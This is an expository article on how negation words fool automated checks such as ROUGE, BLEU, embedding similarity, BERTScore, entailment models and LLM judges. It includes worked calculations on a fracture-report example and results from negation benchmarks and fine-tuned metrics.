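# Negation errors in automated faithfulness and safety checks

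## What negation changes in a text, and what automated checks compare

"The X-ray shows no fracture" and "The X-ray shows a fracture" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. If a radiologist wrote the first sentence and a language model wrote the second in its summary of the report, software that checks the summary should reject it. It should also accept "The X-ray does not show a fracture", which means the same as the radiologist's sentence even though the radiologist never wrote "not". A negation error in such a check is a wrong verdict caused by the presence or absence of a negative word.

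Negation is a word or construction that denies a statement or part of it, such as "not", "no", "never" or "without". Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, cite counts that found negation in over 28 percent of sentences in English books, 27 percent in conversations and over 13 percent in biomedical papers. Negation cues, the words that signal a negation, can be single words ("not", "few", "forbid"), phrases ("no longer", "with the exception of") or words with a negative prefix or suffix ("impossible", "careless"). Tan and Blanco assembled 214 English cues, 167 of them formed with a prefix or suffix. Spelling alone is a poor way to identify cues of this kind, because "atypical" and "attention" both start with "a" but only "atypical" contains a negation.

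### Polarity and scope

Polarity is whether a statement affirms or denies something. A polarity flip turns an affirmed statement into a denied one, or the reverse, without changing anything else. The two fracture sentences differ by a polarity flip, so they are a minimal pair, meaning two texts that differ only in the feature under test.

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues) gives the example "She did not go to the movies, but went to the theater instead", where the scope includes the trip to the movies but not the theater. Moving one word can change the scope. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (Truong, Cohn and colleagues, 2022) gives two sentences made of the same seven words. "He was here not ten minutes ago" means he was here less than ten minutes ago, while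 "He was not here ten minutes ago" means he was somewhere else at that time. A negative word can also be part of a phrase that leaves the main claim affirmative. For example, people who "were friends in no time" did become friends.

In some sentences, the scope of the negation is ambiguous. "Every man didn't win" can mean that all of the men lost or that at least one did, so a check comparing it with a source has no clearly right answer.

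### Kinds of reversal

So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, built a multiple-choice test around the difference between negating a whole sentence and doing something that merely resembles it. Each of the 1,261 test items gives a sentence and four rewordings, and the task is to pick the one that negates the whole. One item starts from a sentence to the effect that chromosome 2 is the second-largest human chromosome and spans more than 242 million base pairs. In abridged form, its options are these:

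| Option | Rewording | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard negation | Chromosome 2 isn't the second-largest human chromosome | The main claim |
| Local negation | Chromosome 2 is the second-largest, but doesn't span 242 million base pairs | A subordinate detail |
| Contradiction | Chromosome 2 is the smallest human chromosome | The main claim, with no negative word |
| Paraphrase | Chromosome 2 is the second-biggest human chromosome | Only the wording |

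Standard negation, or full-sentence negation, denies the main predicate of a sentence. For sentences with several joined clauses, So and colleagues define it by the rules of logic. If Neg(P) is the negation of P, then under negation "P and Q" becomes "Neg(P) or Neg(Q)", "P or Q" becomes "Neg(P) and Neg(Q)", and "if P, Q" becomes "P and Neg(Q)". For example, the full negation of "He passed the test and received an award" is "He did not pass the test or did not receive an award".

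Local negation denies a verb outside the main clause, as when "The man who owns the car is my neighbor" becomes "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor". So and colleagues also count a sentence as local negation if it denies only one of two joined clauses, as in "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting". That sentence is not the exact logical opposite of "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", but the two cannot both be true. The benchmark's task therefore differs from that of a faithfulness check, which has to find out whether anything in the text is wrong and should accept only the paraphrase among the four rewordings of the chromosome sentence. The distinction is not easy for people either. Eleven native or highly proficient English speakers picked the standard negation 78 percent of the time on average, with individual scores from 58 to 96 percent.

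Two texts can contradict each other without a negative word. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article in which the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine and a summary in which the regulator rejected it. Changed numbers and swapped names ("Alice hired Bob", "Bob hired Alice") also produce contradictions, as do adverbs such as "rarely" and "seldom". "She often goes out" conflicts with "She rarely goes out", although she goes out in both. Truong and colleagues class these adverbs as approximate negators because they put a quantity close to zero without denying it outright.

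Antonyms differ in whether denying one implies the other. "Alive" and "dead" are complementary, so anyone who is not one is the other. "Hot" and "cold" are gradable, so soup that is not hot may be lukewarm. So and colleagues accept only complementary antonyms as standard negation. They treat "unhappy" as a contradiction of "happy" rather than a negation, since a person may be neither. Petcu and colleagues classify "unhappy" as negation by prefix and treat such forms as equivalent to forms with "not". This equivalence works for "impossible" and "not possible" but less well for "unhappy" and "not happy".

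The two negatives in a double negation seldom cancel exactly. "Not bad" can be an understatement of "good", and "not unattractive" suggests looks somewhat above the middle of the scale. In one study, So and colleagues tried double negatives as paraphrases, such as "does not fail to fuse" for "fuses", but dropped them because the meaning shifted slightly. A meaning-preserving negation adds a negation and replaces another word with its opposite, as when "The attempt failed" becomes "The attempt did not succeed". These rewordings are a natural counterpart to polarity flips in a test, because both add a "not" but require opposite verdicts.

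Petcu and colleagues' taxonomy, designed for search engines, sorts negation by how it arises. Logical operators include "not" and "no", prefixes and suffixes, words of exception such as "besides", and quantifiers such as "all" and "some". Lexical negation lies in the meaning of a word, either by itself ("refuse", "deny") or only in contrast to another word ("fast" against "slow" or "moderate"). A reader can spot "not", "besides", "un-" and "deny" in a single sentence. Quantifiers and antonyms count as negation only in a comparison of two texts, so no list of negative words will find a change from "fast" to "slow". Not every such contrast is a conflict. "All patients recovered" and "No patients recovered" cannot both be true, but "Some patients recovered" and "Some patients did not recover" can.

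### What the checks take in and give out

An overlap metric compares a machine-written text with a reference, a trusted text usually written by a person. Its score, normally between 0 and 1, rises as the two texts share more words or word sequences. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighboring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. BLEU counts sequences of up to four words and penalizes short outputs. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, examined 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found BLEU in 81.5 percent of those on machine translation. In medicine, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, describe ROUGE-L as the standard automated score for summaries, and *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*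 lists BLEU and ROUGE among the most common scores for machine-written radiology reports.

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that programs can compare it with other texts. An embedding check takes two texts and returns their cosine similarity, which measures the angle between their lists and is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Many search engines use embeddings to rank documents against a query. BERTScore computes an embedding for each word in its context and pairs the word with its closest match in the other text. *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery* used BERTScore, BLEU and ROUGE to score model-written summaries against physicians' own.

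Turning a similarity score into a pass or fail requires a threshold, and thresholds vary between studies. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) found studies that counted an answer as correct at a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, others that required 0.5, and one that also used a cosine similarity above 0.9. Whether a reversed sentence passes depends on both the threshold and how much the added "not" changes the score.

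An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis, in that order, and outputs one of three labels, a task called natural language inference (NLI). The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Truong and colleagues illustrate the labels with the premise "She didn't promise to help him", which entails "She didn't promise him help", contradicts "She promised to help him", and is neutral toward "She promised not to help him". To check a summary, a developer uses the source as the premise and each summary sentence as a hypothesis. FactCC, a checker that *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) describes, works this way but has only two labels, entailed and not entailed, so a user cannot tell whether the model labeled a sentence "not entailed" for reversing the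 source or for adding unsupported information.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or classify another text. The prompt often includes a source or reference as well as the text, and the judge produces a score, a label or a written assessment. Among the papers that Yang and colleagues examined, fewer than 1 percent used such judges before 2023, and 46 percent did in 2025. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) discusses their use for summaries, for labeling data and for safety alignment, the effort to keep models from harmful behavior. The judge also has to interpret its instructions, so it can misread a negation in the question ("Which of these statements is not supported?") as well as in the text.

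A safety classifier labels a prompt, an answer or both as harmful or harmless, often with a probability. It usually has no reference to compare the text with. Online platforms use such classifiers to find hate speech, and developers use classifiers called guard models to block dangerous requests to a language model and dangerous answers from it. A negation can be the only difference between bad advice ("Take these tablets with alcohol") and a warning ("Never take these tablets with alcohol").

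### Faithful, true and safe

A text is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) describes a model-written summary that dated a London mayoral election to 2016. The year was correct, but the news article did not contain it, so the detail was true and unfaithful. A polarity flip can also be true and unfaithful, as when a source wrongly states that a drug is safe and the summary says "not safe". The word "hallucination" can mean either unfaithful or false content. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), it used to mean content without support in the input and now often means content that is false about the world.

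Valjakka and colleagues express the two standards in symbols, where R is the reference and c is a claim in the answer. Under faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that R does not entail (R ⊭ c). Under factual correctness, it fails if it contains any claim that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c) or any specific claim that is untrue. A true detail that is missing from the reference fails only under faithfulness. A claim that reverses something the reference states fails under both, so the choice of standard should make no difference for plain reversals.

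Safety is independent of both faithfulness and truth. A faithful, true summary of instructions for making a poison is still harmful, and a wrong date for a battle is usually harmless.

### Two opposite errors

A check that accepts or rejects texts can go wrong in two ways.

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Text is false, unfaithful or harmful** | **False pass**: "shows a fracture" for "shows no fracture" | Correct |
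| **Text is correct or harmless** | Correct | **False alarm**: rejecting "did not succeed" for "failed" |

The literature has no fixed names for false alarms and false passes. Valjakka and colleagues treat the detection of a hallucination as the positive result, so a false alarm is a "false positive" in their terms. Papers that treat acceptance as the positive result use the same phrase for a false pass.

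A test that contains only polarity flips, or only meaning-preserving negations, measures only one of the errors. If every item is a polarity flip made with "not", a program can get a perfect score by rejecting any text with more or fewer negative words than its source, even though it would also reject "did not succeed" as a rewording of "failed". If every item is a meaning-preserving negation, a program that compares only the topics of the two texts would get a perfect score, even though it would accept every reversal. There is a practical risk that an entailment model would pass the first test by relying on negative words, because these correlate with the contradiction label in some of the data used to train such models.

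*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) is a test that exposes both shortcuts. Each set has six versions of one inference. The version without negation is neutral, because a cowboy who fell off a horse did not necessarily fall off a racehorse. Negating the fall changes the label to entailment, because a cowboy who did not fall off any horse did not fall off a racehorse. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the fall is outside the negation's scope, so the label stays neutral. The other three versions have two negations each, with both, one or neither applying to the fall.

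She and colleagues describe a simple program that skips every negation. It labels four of the six versions correctly and fails the two in which exactly one negation applies to the fall. Another of their programs changes the label whenever it finds exactly one negation, regardless of scope. Worked through by hand, this program also gets four versions right. It fails when a lone "not" applies to something else, and when only one of two negations applies to the fall. Both programs score two thirds overall, so only the results for each version show which one skips negations and which one counts them.

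## Why overlap and embedding scores change little when "not" is added

Suppose a check uses a radiologist's sentence, "The scan shows evidence of a fracture in the left wrist", as its reference. One machine-written version, "The scan shows no evidence of a fracture in the left wrist", is a polarity flip. Another, "Imaging reveals a broken left wrist", keeps the meaning but changes most of the words. The check should reject the flip and accept the paraphrase. Overlap metrics score the flip much higher, because it contains all 11 words of the reference and the paraphrase contains only three.

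### The wrist example in ROUGE and BLEU

The precision (P) of ROUGE-1 is the share of words in the machine-written text that match the reference, and its recall (R) is the share of words in the reference that match the machine-written text. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2 × shared words / (words in reference + words in text)

The reference has 11 words. The reversed text has 12 and includes all 11, so its precision is 11/12, its recall is 11/11 and its F1 is 22/23, or 0.96. The paraphrase has six words and shares only "a", "left" and "wrist" with the reference, so its precision is 3/6, its recall is 3/11 and its F1 is 6/17, or 0.35.

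ROUGE-2 applies the same formula to word pairs. The reference has 10 pairs and the reversed text has 11. Inserting "no" breaks up "shows evidence" and creates "shows no" and "no evidence", which leaves nine shared pairs and an F1 of 18/21, or 0.86. The paraphrase shares one pair, "left wrist", and scores 2/15, or 0.13.

ROUGE-L rewards words that appear in the same order as in the reference. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, illustrated its advantage with the reference "police killed the gunman". ROUGE-2 gives "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" the same score, while ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. But inserting "no" doesn't change the order of the other words, so ROUGE-L gives the wrist sentences the same scores as ROUGE-1 does.

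BLEU uses precision for sequences of one to four words (p₁ to p₄) and takes their geometric mean:

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the text is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference and c the length of the text. For the reversed text, the four precisions are 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9. Their product is about 0.29, and its fourth root is 0.73. The paraphrase has no sequence of three words in common with the reference, so p₃ and the whole score are 0. Some versions of BLEU smooth the counts to avoid such zeros. Adding one to the counts for sequences of two or more words, for example, would raise the paraphrase's score only to about 0.13.

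| Score | Reversed text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 22/23 = 0.96 | 6/17 = 0.35 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 18/21 = 0.86 | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 22/23 = 0.96 | 6/17 = 0.35 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.73 | 0 |

No threshold on any of these scores accepts the paraphrase and rejects the reversed text. Valjakka and colleagues found two ROUGE-L thresholds in use, 0.3 and 0.5. Both texts would pass at 0.3, while at 0.5 the reversed text would pass and the paraphrase would fail.

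Lin originally defined ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 as recall alone. Under that definition, the reversed text gets a perfect ROUGE-1 score of 11/11 because recall ignores extra words. The opposite mistake, omitting a "no" that the reference contains, lowers recall slightly, to 11/12. Its F1 is again 22/23, and its BLEU-4 is 0.74.

### Word weights, extra references and length

Replacing "no" with "clear" in the reversed text gives "The scan shows clear evidence of a fracture in the left wrist". This sentence agrees with the reference but has the same ROUGE and BLEU scores as the reversed text, because the formulas treat an unmatched word the same way whichever word it is. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, point out that BLEU therefore penalizes an error in a word that decides a sentence's sentiment no more than any other error.

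Giving words different weights can make a metric even less sensitive to negation. METEOR is an overlap metric that also matches synonyms and different forms of a word, and its later versions give less weight to function words such as "the" and "of". Saadany and Orăsan describe an Arabic tweet that Twitter's translation tool ended with "may God forgive you" instead of "may God not forgive you". METEOR deducts little for the missing "not" because it counts as a function word. Lin also tested ROUGE after removing stopwords, which are very common words on a fixed list. If the list includes "no", the reversed wrist sentence becomes identical to the reference and scores 1.

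Adding references can correct the paraphrase's low score but not the reversed text's high score, because ROUGE compares the text with each reference and keeps the highest result. A second reference such as "Imaging shows a broken left wrist" would raise the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 score from 0.35 to 0.83, but the reversed text would keep its 0.96 from the first reference.

The effect of length follows from the F1 formula. Take a text of n words that matches its reference exactly, and insert one word that the reference lacks. The texts now share n words and have 2n + 1 in total, so

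ROUGE-1 F1 = 2n / (2n + 1)

The loss is 1/(2n + 1), which is 1/23 for the wrist sentence and 1/201 for a text of 100 words. BLEU loses more because one inserted word interrupts several longer sequences. If the new word has at least three words on each side, the product of the four precisions simplifies to (n − 4)(n − 6) / ((n + 1)(n − 1)). At 100 words, this gives a BLEU-4 score of 0.97. Standard BLEU also pools counts across all the texts in a test set, so a single "no" barely changes the final score.

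Adding a negation changes the scores of very short texts more. If the reference is "Fracture", changing the text from "Fracture" to "No fracture" lowers ROUGE-1 from 1 to 2/3, but the correct paraphrase "Broken bone" would score 0.

### Cosine similarity and the average of word vectors

Embeddings address the problem with paraphrases, since a model can give "fracture" and "broken" similar vectors, or lists of numbers. In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) give an example in which the reference is "people like foreign cars" and BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars". They designed their metric to avoid this kind of error. Scoring paraphrases higher reduces false alarms, but it does not by itself lower the score of a sentence whose meaning has been reversed.

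For two text vectors a and b, cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator divides out the vectors' lengths. A simple way to get a vector for a sentence is to average the vectors of its words. In *SemEval-2017 Task 1*, Cer, Diab and colleagues (2017) summed word vectors to find sentence pairs with likely overlap in meaning for a similarity test. Summing gives the same cosine as averaging.

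Let m be the average of n word vectors, and let v be the vector of an added word such as "no". The new average is

(nm + v) / (n + 1) = m + (v − m) / (n + 1)

Adding a word with vector v to a sentence of n words whose vectors average m moves the average by only (v − m)/(n + 1). For the wrist sentence, that is one twelfth of the difference between v and m. If v is as long as m and at a right angle to it, the cosine between the old and new averages is 11/√122, or 0.996. If v is three times as long as m and at the same angle, the cosine is 0.96.

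The cosine would stay at 1 even if the vector for "no" were v = −m, exactly opposite to the sentence vector m, because the new average would be shorter but point in the same direction. The cosine would become negative only if "no" had a component against m more than 11 times as long as m.

Averaging also discards word order, so "He was here not ten minutes ago" and "He was not here ten minutes ago" have identical averages and a cosine similarity of 1.

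### Why the average is only a sketch

Modern encoders, the models that produce embeddings, compute each word's vector from the words around it, as Zhang and colleagues describe for BERT and other contextual encoders. Adding "no" can therefore change the vectors for "evidence", "fracture" and "wrist", so an encoder could in principle place the two wrist sentences far apart. The formula for the average covers only the new word's direct contribution and leaves out these changes.

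BERTScore matches these contextual vectors between the two texts. Each vector belongs to a token, which is a word or a piece of a word. If the reference has k tokens with vectors xᵢ, and the text has l tokens with vectors yⱼ, then

R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/l) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

This matching is greedy: each token is matched to the most similar token in the other sentence, even if another token already has the same match. Assume that every word in the wrist sentence is one token and that adding "no" leaves the other vectors unchanged. All 11 reference tokens then have an exact match, so R is 1. Only "no" has no exact match, and if its highest cosine with any reference token is s, P is (11 + s)/12. With s = 0, the final score is 22/23, the same as ROUGE-1. With s = 0.5, it rises to 0.98 because "no" gets partial credit for resembling another word. In a real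 encoder, the other vectors do change, so R falls below 1 by an amount that depends on the model.

BERTScore can optionally give rare words more weight. Each word's weight is the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain it. If half of the reference sentences in a set of radiology reports contain "no" and one in a thousand contains "wrist", "no" gets one tenth the weight of "wrist".

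*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether CLIP, a trained model that embeds both images and captions, responds to negation. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the vector for an object's name from the vector for "not" plus that name. The difference pointed in a broadly similar direction for different objects, so the caption vectors did contain a signal for negation. But "a dog" and "no dog" would rank a collection of pictures in almost the same order, since the two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 across object types. For queries of the form "no X", a picture without X outscored a picture with X only about 12 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Amplifying the part of the caption vector not explained by the object's name raised this to about 66 percent. These numbers do not carry over to comparisons of two texts, because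 pictures contain no negative words, but they show that an encoder can represent negation and still produce scores that depend mainly on the object's name.

### Topic as a training target

An encoder has little reason to separate a statement from its denial if its training data do not reward it for doing so. As *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains, the notion of similarity that a model learns depends on what its developers trained it to do. A common method is contrastive learning, for which *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) gives the following loss, the quantity that training reduces:

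L = −log [ exp(f(s, s⁺)) / (exp(f(s, s⁺)) + exp(f(s, s⁻))) ]

Here f is cosine similarity, s is a text, s⁺ is a text that should be close to s, and s⁻ is one that should be far from it. If s is the wrist sentence, s⁺ could be its paraphrase and s⁻ a sentence about a lung infection. A model can then get a low loss by detecting that two of the sentences are about wrists. The developer would have to use the reversed sentence as s⁻ to make the model attend to "no".

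Human similarity ratings, another source of training data, are also higher when sentences share a topic. Cer and colleagues introduced the STS Benchmark, a set of 8,628 sentence pairs for training and testing similarity models. People rated the pairs on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 5 (equivalent in meaning), which has no level for contradiction. A rating of 1 means the sentences are not equivalent but are on the same topic, and a 3 means they are roughly equivalent but some important information differs or is missing.

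One sentence pair from the 2017 competition describes a girl in water "without goggles or a swimming cap" and a girl in water with both. People rated the pair's similarity 3.0 on average, so a model that reproduced the human ratings perfectly would rate this reversal well above two sentences that only share a topic. Four of five leading systems, most of which combined several measures of similarity, rated it even higher, between 4.0 and 4.8, while the fifth rated it 0.1.

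The older SICK dataset shows a similar pattern. Its 9,927 sentence pairs are rated for relatedness, which is looser than similarity ("night" and "day" are closely related but not similar in meaning). *Determining Semantic Textual Similarity using Natural Deduction Proofs* (2017) reports that contradictory pairs tended to have slightly higher ratings than the average pair.

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, argues that the STS scale is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. This is a little too strong, since people did take two points off the swimming pair. The ratings would support a middling score for a reversal, but not a score close to that of an exact paraphrase. Some of the gap between the human ratings and the systems' scores could arise because "not" is only one word among many shared words.

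For many uses, developers want texts on the same topic to have similar embeddings. Someone searching for whether a drug causes headaches needs both the studies that found an effect and those that did not. Cao warns that training a general-purpose encoder on negation data could make it worse at such tasks. He proposes leaving the encoder unchanged and, only for tasks that depend on negation, giving more weight to the entries of its vectors that best separate denials from paraphrases. In a faithfulness check, the emphasis on topic is a weakness. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that completely different sentences can have highly similar embeddings just because their subject matter is similar.

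BERTScore uses a type of encoder that mostly learns by predicting missing words from their context, and Zhang and colleagues did not train it to rate similarity. "Great" and "terrible" fit many of the same gaps, such as "The food was ...". Saadany and Orăsan say this is why opposites often have similar vectors. Much the same is true of "a" and "no" in "The scan shows ... fracture".

### How much the argument can predict

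The ROUGE and BLEU results follow from arithmetic, so they apply to any text that differs from its reference by one inserted word. For embeddings, the argument supports only the prediction that the change will tend to be small. The size of the change depends on how far "not" alters the other words' vectors and on which pairs the developers used in training. One system's score of 0.1 for the swimming pair shows that software can also react to negation too strongly.

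Scores from different encoders are also hard to compare. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026) explains that encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a large positive cosine, and its level varies from one encoder to another. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, that cosine would be close to 0. Suppose adding "not" lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.95. This drop is a twentieth of the usable range if unrelated texts score about 0, but a third if they score about 0.85.

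Zhang and colleagues correct for this in BERTScore by measuring the average score b of random sentence pairs and converting each score x to (x − b)/(1 − b). The conversion spreads the scores out but keeps their order, so a reversed sentence that outscored a correct paraphrase will still outscore it. Only measurements on trained models can show how often that happens. In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two versions of a 44-word sentence about grants differed only by the words "very well" and had a cosine of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

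## Controlled edits of evaluation metrics and embedding models

Researchers test how a trained model responds to negation by changing one thing in a text and scoring the text before and after. Because score scales differ between models, researchers compare the drop in score with a reference, such as the drop caused by another error or the score of a correct paraphrase.

### Early tests on translation metrics

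An early example is an Arabic tweet that Twitter's tool translated without its "not", turning a curse into a blessing. Saadany and Orăsan report that METEOR gave 0.91 to the faulty translation and 0.99 to a correct one that matched the reference word for word.

They also edited 100 restaurant reviews by hand. They changed "But the staff was so horrible to us" to "so horrible to him", which kept the sentiment, and to "so nice to us", which reversed it. For each of BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, the average scores of the two kinds of edit differed by at most 3 points out of 100. In a review that called a restaurant's pizza "the best", changing "best" to "worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86, while changing "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" gave 0.90. METEOR gave both versions 0.50. These reversals swap a word for its opposite rather than adding "not".

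BERTScore's results on real translations of tweets were more mixed. It gave 0.89 to a translation that had "anger" where the reference had "happiness", but only 0.52 to "My love is like clouds", a correct version of "Sweetie like clouds". On average, its scores for tweets written in English still fell as the translations distorted the sentiment more. The annotators counted missing negations together with mistranslated hashtags, idioms and ambiguous words, so these averages don't isolate the effect of negation.

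In *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) tested 14 metrics on a much larger set of edits. They took 100 sentences of 15 to 25 words from each of ten languages, translated them into English with Google Translate and corrected any serious mistakes. They then made 35 kinds of edit, most of which introduce exactly one error. For example, the negation edit changes a committee that "recommended" a resignation into one that "didn't recommend" it, and the antonym edit changes "the pain" that an athlete cannot relieve into "the pleasure".

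One of their measures is accuracy, the share of cases in which a metric scores the original translation above the edited one. Across the ten kinds of error they class as critical, BERTScore reached 98 percent, BLEU 80 percent and ROUGE-2 77 percent. A tie counts as a failure, which lowers the accuracy of overlap metrics in particular. For example, if the reference says "suffering", changing "pain" to "pleasure" in the translation replaces one unmatched word with another and leaves the BLEU score unchanged.

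An accuracy of 98 percent sounds reassuring, but a metric gets credit for any drop, however small. To measure the size of the drop, Karpinska and colleagues computed a sensitivity ratio for each sentence and averaged it over all sentences with the same edit:

z = [s(original) − s(edited)] / [s(original) − s(empty)]

Here, s is the metric's score, and the empty text is a single full stop. The ratio z is 0 if the edit made no difference and 1 if it lowered the score as much as deleting the whole translation. For example, if a metric gives 0.80 to the original, 0.75 to the negated version and 0.40 to the full stop, z is 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13. The ratio makes metrics with different scales roughly comparable, although it depends heavily on how each one scores an empty text.

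Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) report in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* that BERTScore had the highest ratios for negation and antonyms, but these were only 0.21 and 0.15. Lowercasing the whole sentence, which does not change its meaning, had a ratio of 0.33.

COMET-QE, a trained metric that compares a translation with the source sentence instead of a reference, had a ratio of 0.16 for negation and 0.46 to 0.72 for repeating the last word. Ending a sentence in "duty free free" therefore lowered its score about three times as much as reversing the meaning of the source. The low ratio for negation may be part of a more general unreliability, since COMET-QE also scored a correct translation above a completely unrelated one only about half the time and gave sentences higher scores without their final punctuation in 88 percent of cases.

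DEMETR compares each original only with a damaged copy. It contains no correct translations with an added "not", so it measures how much a metric's score changes when the meaning is reversed but cannot detect false alarms.

### Training a metric on negated sentences

Anschütz and colleagues tried to correct the weak response by training on negated sentences. They wrote a program that checks a sentence's grammatical structure for a negation and removes any it finds, so that "I have never been to Paris" becomes "I have been to Paris". Otherwise, it finds the main verb and either negates its auxiliary ("I will be there" becomes "I won't be there") or adds a negated form of "do" ("I enjoyed it" becomes "I did not enjoy it"). The program handles only negations of verbs and makes some mistakes, such as not adjusting the "yet" in "I have not yet been there".

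This program used online reviews to produce only 2,110 of the roughly 17,000 original negated pairs in their dataset, CANNOT. Almost 15,000 came from an existing collection of Wikipedia claims and refutations, in which people had often negated the claim or replaced a word with its antonym. Anschütz and colleagues kept only pairs that shared most of their words and were similar in length. They used a language model to paraphrase each reference, then added a copy of every pair in reverse order. The final 68,780 pairs are half negated, with a target score of 0, and half paraphrased, with a target score of 1.

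They combined these pairs with 9,264 human ratings of translations and fine-tuned two models, meaning that they continued the training of existing ones. NegBLEURT started from BLEURT, a metric in which a language model reads the reference and the text and predicts a quality score. NegMPNet started from all-mpnet-base-v2 (MPNet for short), a widely used embedding model. These are some of the DEMETR ratios that Anschütz and colleagues report:

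| Edit | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT | MPNet | NegMPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Antonym | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Wrong number | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Wrong gender of pronoun | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled words | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

NegBLEURT scores a sentence with its meaning reversed almost as low as an empty one, but its score hardly changes when the words are shuffled into nonsense. The fine-tuning may not have caused this, because Anschütz and colleagues didn't start from BLEURT-20. They fine-tuned a far smaller version of BLEURT, which was already insensitive to swapped words on another benchmark. Because of this difference in starting models, the table also doesn't show exactly how much of the gain on negation came from the new data.

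On MTEB, a large collection of tests for embedding models, NegMPNet's average score for retrieval (finding relevant documents) was 36.1, compared with 43.1 for the model it was built from. Its clustering score fell from 43.7 to 38.5, while its classification score rose from 65.1 to 70.8. Two of the largest losses were on ArguAna (46.5 to 19.5), where the task is to find counterarguments, and SciFact (65.6 to 30.8), where a relevant document may support or refute a claim. A model that pushes contradictory texts apart would be expected to do worse at finding documents that disagree with the query.

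Anschütz and colleagues also retrained NegBLEURT several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. Its ratio for negation fell from 0.93 to 0.35 without the Wikipedia pairs, but only to 0.82 without the reviews that the program had negated. Removing 281 samples from *Not another Negation Benchmark* lowered the ratio to 0.74, while removing 399 samples from another small source raised it to 1.02. Such large changes from so few samples suggest that some of the differences are chance variation between training runs.

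The experiments do not show whether the new models cause false alarms. In training, a text that differed from its reference mainly by a "not" always had a target of 0, and the paraphrases with a target of 1 may never have contained an added negation. NegBLEURT could therefore have learned to reject "The attempt did not succeed" as a paraphrase of "The attempt failed". Anschütz and colleagues reasonably take the higher ratio for antonyms as evidence that their models learned more than the presence of "not", but the Wikipedia pairs also contained antonyms with a target of 0. A model that penalizes "not" and antonyms separately would do well on DEMETR and still reject a sentence in which the two cancel out.

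### Paraphrases and denials in current embedding models

A similarity-based check is unreliable if a denial scores higher than a correct paraphrase. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) measured the angle between sentence vectors after different kinds of edit, where a larger angle means a lower cosine similarity. They used Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the sentences, which were built around 1,200 chosen words.

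| Model | Synonym | Added negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 18.1° | 38.5° | 42.6° |
| SimCSE | 9.4° | 26.8° | 26.2° |
| LLaMA2 | 12.9° | 22.8° | 26.4° |
| LLaMA3 | 12.4° | 21.8° | 27.2° |
| Mistral | 11.2° | 19.7° | 25.9° |
| OLMo | 13.8° | 24.5° | 31.2° |
| OpenELM | 8.6° | 13.0° | 20.1° |

In all seven models, negating a sentence changed its embedding more than substituting a synonym did, so "not" did affect the embeddings. But in six of the seven, paraphrasing the sentence changed its embedding even more. For LLaMA3, the average angles correspond to cosines of about 0.93 for negations and 0.89 for paraphrases. For SimCSE, which its developers trained specifically to compare sentences, the two changes were about equal. The paraphrases and negations started from different sentences, so the table compares averages and cannot show how often a negation is closer to the original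 sentence than a paraphrase of that same sentence.

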